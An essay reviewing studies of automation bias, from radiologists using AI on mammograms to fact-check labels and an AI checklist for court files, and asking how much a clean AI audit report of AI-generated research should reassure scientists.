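Readers did not reliably notice that the program had become worse. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in the new cases, compared with about a third or fewer in the earlier sets. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting.

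### The same readers with and without AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of comparing different groups by testing the same readers twice. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The researchers had chosen 14 cancers that the AI missed, and on these the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

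The set also contained 14 mammograms without cancer on which the AI had raised a false alarm. Readers' specificity on these rose from 21% to 39% with AI, although following its marks would have lowered it. Readers may have been reassured by low scores beside the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal case in which the AI marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked the case as suspicious without AI, and only two did with it. Scientists could react in the same way when an auditor labels a finding "advisory".

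Readers may also have become less willing to call anyone back in the second round. This would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, even without any influence from the AI. Every reader worked without AI first, so the design cannot rule this out. Still, a fall of 32 points on the missed cancers is large, and it agrees with the earlier CAD result.

### Looking at a cancer and dismissing it

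Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second with AI, down from 0.47 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers concluded readers searched less when the AI marked nothing in the right place. But the rate of pauses fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless.

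Such mistakes are common even without an aid. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes research by Kundel and Nodine, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they looked for nodules in chest X-rays. In about 30% of their errors, the radiologists never looked at the nodule. In another 25% they looked at it only briefly, and in 45% they looked at it for more than 0.6 seconds but still made the wrong decision.

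An aid can affect that decision as well as the search. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers sometimes noticed an abnormality, saw that the program had not marked it, and took the missing mark as a sign that it was benign. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* offers some support from an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign mass when a CAD mark pointed to the wrong place. The same laboratory has found this effect in only some of its experiments.

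A scientist could make the same mistake with an unflagged file by noticing an odd line of code and assuming it is fine because the auditor read it too. Telling reviewers to look at everything would not prevent this.

### Wrong ratings

In the studies described so far, the software failed to point something out. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when it gives a wrong answer. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast images. Each mammogram came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

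| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the AI rating was correct | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are mainly commission errors, because the radiologists accepted a rating from the supposed AI. Some publications classify the errors by their medical result instead. For example, AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) uses "omission" for any cancer that a reader diagnoses as normal, even if the reader followed an explicit wrong rating.

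The radiologists never rated the mammograms without advice, so the study cannot show how many of the 12 they would have got wrong anyway. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain all of the fall from 80% to 20%, but could explain part of it. The aid was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The results show clearly that experts can follow bad advice, but they are weak evidence of how often experts do so at work.

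*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how nine readers, with and without AI, assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers.

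Experience may therefore protect people better against wrong flags than against missing ones. In the study by Taib and colleagues, experienced readers also coped well with the AI's false alarms but missed many of the cancers it left unmarked. An expert can examine a flag and find a reason to reject it, but has nothing specific to examine when a flag is missing.

### Advice that arrives after the first reading

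Several conferences and journals withhold AI reports until reviewers have finished, to protect the reviewers' independence. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues tested a similar precaution with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases (65 of 180). When they saw it after giving their own, they changed a correct rating to match the wrong one in 33.9% (61 of 180).

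Forming an opinion first therefore gave little protection against a wrong AI rating. It might still protect the reader's own search, but this experiment did not test that, since every mammogram came with an AI rating and none required the reader to find something the AI had left out. Showing a scientist the audit report late could keep it from influencing which suspicions they list, but the report could still persuade them to drop a correct one.

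Both figures fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%, when the radiologists also saw a heatmap of the image areas behind the AI's rating. The heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had already seen the mammograms twice, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

### Where readers look when the AI is accurate

Radiologists can search less of an image without becoming less accurate. In 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). The AI rated each examination, and the radiologists could press a button to show its marks.

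| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast area they looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Time before they first looked at the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. It rose significantly, as did the time readers spent looking at the cancer. The share of the breast they examined fell significantly, by about a seventh. The other differences could be due to chance.

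*Sharper Screening*, a summary of the study, explains that radiologists searched more widely before they switched on the marks and then concentrated on the marked regions. They also spent less time on examinations that the AI rated low risk and more on those it rated medium-high. This behaviour worries people who study automation bias, but in this study it accompanied better results.

The AI alone outperformed the radiologists who used it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial in which the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe suggested that the radiologists could have trusted the AI more. They made some of their errors by overruling its correct advice, and a study that counts only the errors people make by following an aid would miss these.

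### A net gain in a trial of 106,000 women

The best evidence that an aid can improve results in practice comes from a Swedish trial reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, and the AI marked suspicious regions for them. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

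Screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the group screened without AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The remaining 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed within about two years of a clear screening result. The difference in the number of interval cancers could easily be due to chance.

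AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings, leaving the AI group with 65 more diagnoses overall. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of those 65 probably had undiagnosed counterparts in the other group. Without AI, many of the additional cancers would probably have gone unnoticed until a later screening. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI helps find more cancers, but weaker evidence that it prevents the misses that become apparent before the next screening.

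This result is compatible with the harm in the smaller experiments, because those experiments deliberately included many cancers that the software had missed. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers, and its marks raise the share of those 90 that a reader finds from 80% to 90%. Suppose also that the share of the ten unmarked cancers that the reader finds falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in the British experiment. The reader then finds nine more marked cancers and about three fewer unmarked ones, a net gain of about six.

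If a weaker AI marks only 65 of the 100 cancers, the same reader gains 6.5 and loses about 11. The gain and loss are equal when the AI marks about 76. Taib and colleagues used a set in which the AI had marked 26 of 40 cancers (65%), so a large loss there is weak evidence of the overall effect in ordinary screening, where a good system misses a much smaller share.

ImageChecker provides a real example of how much the mix of cases matters. The program had no significant effect on average in the original trial, yet readers using it did considerably worse on the cases that Alberdi and colleagues had selected. A good average can also depend on the product. Older CAD spread widely in the United States, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit, as Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

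The Swedish trial has not shown whether radiologists missed more of the cancers that the AI rated as low risk. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, its researchers plan to run the AI on the mammograms from the ordinary-screening group, which would let them compare similar examinations read with and without it. The comparison would give the first good estimate of *h* from routine work on such a scale. That estimate would still combine the effect of the AI's rating with the effect of having fewer readers, because only one radiologist read each low-risk examination in the AI group.

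### Second abnormalities and rare targets

Two older findings about visual search help explain why an unmarked problem is easy to miss. Radiologists who find one abnormality are more likely to miss another in the same image, an effect known as satisfaction of search. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues tested this by adding simulated lung nodules to chest X-rays that already contained other abnormalities. Radiologists were worse at detecting the original abnormalities when a nodule was present.

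An audit report gives the scientist a first finding before they start looking. If the finding is real and serious, such as test data leaking into training, the scientist may feel that the audit has worked and send the project back without noticing a separate error in the statistics. A false flag may have less of this effect, because a reviewer who rejects it has not yet found anything. This could be one reason false marks did less harm than no marks in the CAD experiment, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

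People also miss targets more often when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer, according to an editorial by Wolfe that Hall (2025) describes in *Mammography Study*. The experiments with AI used sets in which half or more of the cases were cancers, so readers were probably more alert than they would be at work, and the effect of a missing mark in practice could be larger than the experiments suggest. An accurate AI makes cancers rarer still among the examinations it leaves unmarked, which gives readers a sound reason to expect nothing there and also makes the remaining cancers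 harder to notice. (How likely an error is after a clean report is a separate calculation.)

Small errors are common in AI-generated research, so rarity may matter little for errors in general. It matters more for a specific serious fault, such as invented data, that a scientist has looked for in dozens of projects and never found.

### What applies to research audits

The finding most likely to carry over to audit reports is that trained experts miss more problems when an aid doesn't flag them, even if they know that the aid makes mistakes. The British readers had years of practice, and Alberdi and colleagues had told their readers to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the program's marks. Scientists who use an audit report will probably also miss more of the problems it doesn't flag.

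The effect is probably not the same size for reviewers who rely on audit reports. A radiologist can view a whole mammogram in half a minute, and unaided readers found 57% to 71% of the cancers that software had missed, so relying on the software could greatly reduce how many they found. Unaided reviewers in the DiscoveryAgent trial found almost none of the planted errors, so a report could hardly reduce that number. The danger is greater when an analysis is short enough for the scientist to read in full and the scientist would have read it carefully without the report.

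Marks on an image also attract the eye directly. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, suggest that this may increase over-reliance on CAD. A flag in an audit report is usually a written argument in a separate document. It should have less influence on where the scientist looks, but unlike a mark on an X-ray, it can persuade the scientist by giving reasons.

Radiologists are looking for one disease and know roughly how common it is. A research project can fail in many unrelated ways, from a wrong unit to an unsuitable control group, and nobody knows how many serious errors the average AI-generated project contains. Scientists therefore have no established figure for how much a clean report should reassure them.

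Screening programmes also eventually learn about many of their mistakes. Women with missed cancers develop symptoms or return for another mammogram, and the programme can then check how the software and the readers assessed the earlier images, whereas an error in a research project may never be discovered. Even with this feedback, radiologists may fail to notice when their software gets worse, so Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall (2026) quotes, recommends that hospitals regularly test it on a separate set of cases. A research group wanting to do the same would first have to build a set of projects whose errors it already knew.

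## What a report with no findings is worth

The more often an auditor flags serious errors when they exist, the more a clean report should reassure a scientist. Several researchers have measured this rate on papers, code and data with known errors.

### How many planted errors auditors miss

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 errors planted in ten open-access psychology papers, ten in each. The errors included faulty statistics, unsuitable measures and unjustified causal claims. Language models found the first set too easily, so Litvak made a harder one, partly by deleting information that a careful reader should notice is missing.

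The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the 11 entries on the leaderboard caught 93, but they made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so we don't know how many of those comments were correct.

The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. In one paper, no system flagged that Litvak had removed the details of the preregistration (a plan that researchers file before they collect data) and the statement that the paper reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the one that gave the result they wanted.

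Litvak cites a test called AbsenceBench, in which models did badly at identifying what had been removed from a document, even when they were also given the original. A report with no findings is therefore weak evidence that a manuscript's authors, human or AI, left nothing out.

The 71% is not a general detection rate, because Litvak chose errors that models found hard, and a language model matched comments to errors with only spot checks by a person. Errors in real papers may also differ in kind. However, Chenhao Tan's research group got a similar figure, 71.6% for its best configuration, when it planted errors in papers from eight other subject areas.

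A scientist might ask a second model to review the same work, hoping to make a clean report more trustworthy. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 samples of software, tutorials and presentation scripts, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean and which contained 150 planted errors in total. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

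The second model helped, but perhaps only because it was a better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. A program did the matching, and it could credit a comment that pointed to the right line but described a different problem.

The mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, or 43%. If the two models had missed errors independently, the pair would have missed about 36%. A second report therefore adds less than an independent one would, as with the AI peer reviewers. Missing content was again hard to detect. In an average review, GPT-5.4 caught 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions.

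### The chance that a serious error remains

A simple formula combines an auditor's detection rate with its false-alarm rate. Let *p* be the chance, before an audit, that a project contains a serious error. Let *r* be the chance that the auditor raises a serious flag on a project with such an error, and *s* the chance that a sound project gets a clean report.

A project can get a clean report in two ways. It may contain a serious error and escape a flag, which has probability *p*(1 − *r*), or it may be sound and get no false alarm, which has probability (1 − *p*)*s*. The chance that a project with a clean report contains a serious error is the first probability divided by the sum of both:

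*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*s*).

Suppose 60% of projects contain a serious error (*p* = 0.6), the auditor flags 70% of those (*r* = 0.7), and it gives clean reports to 80% of sound projects (*s* = 0.8). Out of 100 projects, 18 of the 60 with a serious error and 32 of the 40 sound ones get clean reports. A project with a clean report therefore has an 18 in 50, or 36%, chance of containing a serious error. That is down from 60%, but few scientists would publish at that risk.

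The answer depends heavily on *r*. With *p* and *s* unchanged, it moves as follows:

| Chance that the auditor flags a flawed project (*r*) | Chance of a serious error after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 0.7 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.97 | 5% |

At *r* = 0.2, a clean report is worthless because flawed and sound projects are equally likely to get one. A clean report is reassuring only if 1 − *r* is smaller than *s*. The auditor's rate of false alarms therefore affects how much a clean report is worth. If the auditor with *r* = 0.7 gave clean reports to only 30% of sound projects, a clean report from it would also leave the chance of an error at 60%.

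The probability of a serious error before the audit, *p*, matters just as much. With *r* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.8, a clean report leaves a 4% chance of a serious error if *p* was 0.1, and a 77% chance if *p* was 0.9. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for AI-generated research in general, but a research group could estimate it for its own system by thoroughly checking a sample of finished projects.

Litvak's 71% is the share of individual errors caught, so it cannot simply replace *r*, the chance that a flawed project gets any serious flag at all. An auditor that catches 71% of errors will nearly always correctly flag at least one in a paper with ten, so a clean report is better evidence against many errors than against a single one. The best system also made about 51 comments per paper. If it comments as much on sound papers, it may hardly ever produce a clean report.

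Dong measured both rates on the same kinds of work, counting an item as flagged if the auditor called any finding a blocker. The last column below shows the formula's result for those rates, assuming that 60% of all items were faulty.

| What the auditor read | Faulty items flagged | Sound items passed | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code, one reading | 61.7% | 80.2% | 42% |
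| Scientific code, eight readings | 72.8% | 64.0% | 39% |
| Data tables, four readings | 46.4% | 97.1% | 45% |
| General-purpose code, eight readings | 30.0% | 84.0% | 56% |
| General-purpose code, 20 readings by three model families | 48.2% | 64.0% | 55% |

Eight readings of scientific code caught more faulty programs than one, but a clean result after eight was only slightly more reassuring, because the extra readings also flagged many more sound programs. On general-purpose code, where the visible tests had already caught the obvious bugs, a clean result hardly changed the odds that a program was faulty. The same may be true of AI-generated research that has been through several rounds of automated correction.

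The scientific-code figures are approximate. An expert review of the benchmark found that some of its tests reject correct programs, so some of the programs counted as faulty may have been correct. An auditor could also do better or worse on a whole project than on these single steps.

The worth of a clean report also depends on the auditor's settings. On CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues raised the share of known bugs that a model caught from 36% to 57% by increasing its reasoning effort, at 23 times the cost. Suppose an auditor caught serious errors at those rates, 60% of the work it audited had a serious error, and it gave a clean report on 80% of the rest. A clean report would then leave a 55% chance of a serious error at the low setting and 45% at the high one, though the two reports could look identical.

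The formula also shows how much a scientist's own checking adds. Suppose a clean report leaves a 36% chance of a serious error. If the scientist then searches carefully enough to catch half of the errors the auditor missed, and finds nothing, the chance falls to 22%. If the clean report leads the scientist to search so lightly that they would catch only a tenth, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 34%. The scientist may feel equally reassured in both cases, since both end with two reviews and no findings.

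### "Nothing found" and "checked and correct"

When an auditor reports only that it found nothing, the scientist can't tell what the search could have found. "The auditor reran the main analysis and got the same five values" is more useful, because the scientist then knows which claim the auditor tested and what result would have contradicted it.

In Dong's tests on data tables, some tables had a shuffled target, so the values to be predicted no longer matched their rows, and others had duplicated rows. The language model flagged none of the 20 tables with shuffled targets and none of the 20 with duplicated rows. For these faults *r* was zero, so the absence of a flag was no evidence that the data were free of them. The model was better at detecting mixed units. In one table, it flagged as impossible an average radius of 1.6 for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres.

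Someone who reads "no problems found in the data" might assume that the auditor had ruled out duplicates, which a general reading of the data can't do. A short program can count duplicate rows, and a report that gave the count would settle the question.

Sometimes an auditor finds nothing because it has no standard to judge the work by. The first three model families that Dong tested missed 57 of the 110 faulty general-purpose programs in every reading. Two language models later rated the task descriptions and agreed that, for 44 of these 57 programs, the description did not determine what the hidden tests required. Similarly, an auditor of research code may be able to confirm that the code excluded 12 participants, but not that it should have, unless someone wrote down the exclusion rule.

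Explicit checks can also miss faults. Dong reran programs and compared their output with the reported results, but missed four planted faults because the true values were close to zero and the changes fell within the comparison's tolerance. An auditor who labels an item "checked" should therefore state what they compared and how closely the values had to agree.

*SpanUQ* (2026) warns of the same danger in a related tool, which highlights the passages of a language model's answer that the model is uncertain about. Users may think the other passages have been checked, when they have not. The risk is greatest when a model confidently repeats the same false statement, because methods that look for inconsistency are then less likely to flag it. The paper did not test whether users make this mistake.

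### Headlines without a warning

The best-known experiments on how people interpret a missing warning come from research on false news. After the 2016 US election, Facebook began adding "disputed" tags to stories that fact-checkers had found false. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested how these tags affected people's judgments of stories without them.

In their first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the participants saw no tags, and the other half saw a tag on six of the false headlines. The tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The researchers named this very small but statistically reliable rise the implied truth effect.

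A second study used a much more visible warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Its 1,568 participants said which headlines they would consider sharing. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would share a false headline stamped "FALSE" | not applicable | 16.1% | 13.7% |
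| Would share a false headline with no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| Would share a true headline with no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| Believed that unstamped headlines had passed a check | not applicable | 38.3% | 16.0% |

The instructions told people in the "FALSE" group that an unstamped headline might be unchecked, but more than a third still believed that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped ones. A note at the top of an audit report that the audit was not exhaustive may be just as easy to forget.

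People were not necessarily wrong to trust unstamped headlines more. In the "FALSE" group, 12 of the 16 false headlines had a stamp, so 80% of the unstamped headlines were true, compared with 50% in the group without stamps. In Pennycook and colleagues' mathematical model, a perfectly rational reader also becomes more confident in a headline when it has no warning. A clean report from any auditor that is better than useless should likewise make a rational reader more confident in what was audited. The experiments show that people become more confident, but not that they become too confident.

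The effect was about a third as large as the drop in belief that the warnings caused, but if warnings reach only a small share of false headlines, belief in false news could still rise overall. Similarly, an auditor that flags a few errors in a large project could lead reviewers to trust the unflagged part more.

The "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the effect on unstamped headlines. With both stamps in use, a headline that had neither was clearly unchecked. An audit report could do the same by listing the parts that passed a specific check, which would mark everything else as unexamined. But people also became less willing to share unstamped true headlines, and scientists might likewise distrust sound work that the auditor had not reached.

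Later evidence for the effect is mixed. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge social-media posts. Participants who saw "AI-Generated" labels on AI-made images were more likely than those who saw no labels to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary, unlabeled photographs.

This resembles the implied truth effect, but the label describes where an image came from, not whether the claim is true. Participants may have treated the label as a warning, or it may have drawn their attention away from other kinds of misinformation. The implied truth effect would also predict more belief in true claims with ordinary photographs, but the labels did not increase it. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of AI labels on text headlines found no such spillover.

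Doubts about the labels did not prevent the effect. Among people who saw only correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabeled AI-generated images. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the result suggests that people can rely on the absence of a warning even when they think some warnings are missing.

### False assurances given to language models

A list of passed checks is useful only if it is accurate, and language models are poor at catching errors in one. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions to examine for security flaws, along with notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely listed a safety check as present, and others falsely listed one as missing.

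False assurances lowered the share of real flaws that models detected, by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and some models did better with them. An alarm sent the model to the relevant line, where it found the safety check and judged the code safe, while an assurance gave it no reason to look there. Seven further models, tested after the researchers had settled on their hypothesis, showed the same asymmetry on average, though its size varied.

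An audit agent that reads an earlier tool's report may therefore repeat a mistaken "passed" instead of correcting it. The scientist would then have two reassuring reports based on one error. Liu and Gao reduced the problem by having the model verify each note in a separate step and then showing it the notes that failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

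These were explicit false statements, such as a claim that a particular line contained a check. The experiment did not test how a model responds when an earlier tool reports nothing.

### Confidence after a clean report

No published experiment appears to have measured how confident people become when an AI review reports no problems in work with known errors. Reports with no findings could plausibly make scientists overconfident, but the evidence for this is indirect.

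The closest results are mixed. Radiologists missed more cancers when software left them unmarked, but those studies measured decisions, not confidence. Developers who started from a machine-written review were not significantly more confident than those who worked alone, but the machine-written reviews contained findings, so this is weak evidence about reviews with none. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels changed which claims people believed but not how confident they said they were.

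That last result suggests that measuring confidence alone could miss the effects of a clean report. A scientist might accept a flawed project, or stop reading early, because of the report and still rate their confidence the same as they would have without it. Researchers would also need to measure what people decided and which errors they found.

A direct test could use projects with known errors and an auditor whose *r* and *s* the researchers had measured. Two groups of scientists would estimate the chance that a serious error remained in the same projects, one group with a clean report and the other without a report. With the worked example's figures, the right answer after a clean report would be 36%, before the scientist did any checking. An average answer of 10% would show overconfidence, and one of 55% would show that scientists had underused the report. The group without a report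 should answer 60%. If it answered 20%, much of the overconfidence would predate the audit.

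## Law students checking court files with an AI checklist

An audit report can give a verdict on every item it covers, so that the reader can check the evidence behind a pass as well as a flag. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of report on court files. The experiment is the strongest evidence so far that a machine-written report can help reviewers more than it harms them.

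A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff that a court makes because the defendant never responded. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check the plaintiff's evidence. They spend about four minutes on each case, and the average file in the study had 55 pages. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before the judgment.

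### A verdict and a quotation for each requirement

The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to draw up seven legal requirements and divide them into smaller questions. One requirement is that a sworn declaration supports the date of the last payment and that the plaintiff sued within four years of that date. A file that fails any of a requirement's questions fails that requirement.

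The AI tool, called the Default Assistant, first converts the file to text and selects the four or ten pages most relevant to a question. GPT-4.1 then copies the quotations and tables it needs for an answer. A program searches for each of them in the original file and discards any it can't find, which removes invented quotations. GPT-4.1 uses the rest to decide whether the file is "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" on that question and writes a short explanation with links to the passages. The model can still misread a quotation or overlook a page that contradicts it.

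### The experiment

Sixty-six law students took part. They had 80 minutes of training, which the researchers had designed with a court attorney who specialises in these reviews, and then reviewed 12 cases each with a limit of ten minutes per case. All of them worked through the same list of requirements on a website, but only some saw the assistant's verdicts and citations. The analysis compares 204 reviews with the assistant and 204 without it. (Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

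Students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, 5.3 percentage points more than those without it. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement. Both differences were statistically significant. Students with the assistant were only 2.2 points more confident on a 100-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The accuracy figure needs care, because most files met most requirements. Someone who marked everything "Satisfied" without opening a file would also have been right about 94% of the time. The court itself came close to doing this. It granted all the requests in a random sample of 92, including six with defects that should have prevented a judgment. It is therefore more useful to count the defects that students found and the sound items that they wrongly rejected. The published rates imply these counts, with recall in brackets:

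| Requirement | Defects | Found without assistant | Found with assistant | Wrong rejections without assistant | Wrong rejections with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 (0.91) | 31 (0.97) | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 (0.68) | 12 (0.63) | 25 | 9 |
| Request consistent with complaint | 18 | 11 (0.61) | 17 (0.94) | 13 | 18 |
| Balance owed | 14 | 11 (0.79) | 12 (0.86) | 26 | 9 |
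| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 (0.50) | 3 (0.50) | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt, and sworn declaration | 0 | not applicable | not applicable | 17 | 7 |
| All seven | 89 | 67 (0.75) | 75 (0.84) | 145 | 77 |

Students with the assistant found slightly more defects and made about half as many wrong rejections. Wrong rejections accounted for 68 of the 76 errors they avoided, so the assistant mainly kept inexperienced reviewers from objecting to adequate evidence. Court staff have much less to gain from this because they rarely reject anything. Scientists would benefit in the same way only if they tend to doubt sound work when they have no report.

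Six of the eight additional defects that students found with the assistant came from one requirement, that the plaintiff's request for judgment must not ask for more than the original complaint did. Worledge and colleagues describe this as a difference of one or two cases, but the rates they report imply six. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and it is the largest of five comparisons. On the other four requirements with defects, students found 58 of 71 with the assistant and 56 without it.

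With so few defects, one more or one fewer can reverse a result. In an earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), recall for the balance owed fell from 0.82 to 0.76 with the assistant. After the researchers removed some unsuitable or incompletely labelled cases, recall rose with the assistant, from 0.79 to 0.86. The experiment showed no sign that the assistant made students miss more defects overall, but it could not have detected a moderate increase in missed defects on any one requirement.

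The correct answers are also slightly uncertain, because they come from a majority vote of three research assistants. On the five requirements with defects, the research assistants agreed with each other 88% to 97% of the time. Students using the AI assistant matched the majority answers about as often (88% to 95%), so some of their apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements.

### Following and overruling the assistant

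The assistant's accuracy implies that about 106 of its 1,428 verdicts (7%) were wrong. Students who saw the wrong verdicts corrected most of them. But they tended to get slightly fewer of these items right than unaided students did, so some students followed wrong advice on questions they could probably have answered alone. Worledge and colleagues call this over-reliance. It affected only a few cases per requirement, and correct advice prevented many more errors than wrong advice caused.

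Students also made mistakes by overruling correct advice. If they corrected more than half of the assistant's 106 wrong verdicts, they left fewer than 53 in place, so at least 38 of their 91 errors were on items where the assistant was right. On whether the request was consistent with the complaint, the assistant alone would have made 14 errors, while the students who used it made 19.

The analysis does not separate wrong "Satisfied" verdicts from wrong "Not Satisfied" ones, although they could affect reviewers differently. An ordinary audit report leaves out a problem that the auditor missed, but this format marks it "Satisfied" with a quotation beside it. A reviewer who accepts that verdict makes a commission error. Liu and Gao found that false assurances misled language models more than false alarms did, and people may react similarly.

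A study of the same format in medical research was less encouraging. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two clinicians to check a model's judgments about possible bias in 24 clinical trials. Each of the 161 judgments came with an exact quotation from the trial report. The clinicians never replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one, but one corrected only 13 of 42 wrong judgments and the other only 18 of 43.

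The clinicians may have trusted the model too much, or the remaining items may have been hard. These explanations cannot be distinguished because no one assessed the trials without the model under the same conditions. The questions required more interpretation than most of those in the court study. For example, deciding whether missing data could have biased a trial takes more judgement than finding a quotation that shows when a debtor last paid. One clinician spent an average of only 19 seconds checking each judgement.

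### Features that may explain the benefit

Many of the assistant's answers were quicker to check than to find. Students using the assistant saved 30% to 34% of their time on the four requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact, such as an address. They saved only 7% on the debtor's agreement to the debt, where they already knew roughly where to look. The chain of ownership required more reasoning, and they found no more defects in it than unaided students did.

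Short citations probably made this checking possible, though the experiment had no group that saw verdicts without citations. A citation can also lead reviewers to read less of the file. In *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019) gave 41 volunteers suggested judgments with the supporting text highlighted. The volunteers worked 25% faster and kept 91% of the judgments, but the researchers did not measure how many were correct. One participant saw a "risk that reviewers would only focus on suggested text, not full text". In a court file, the cited page might support a date that another page contradicts.

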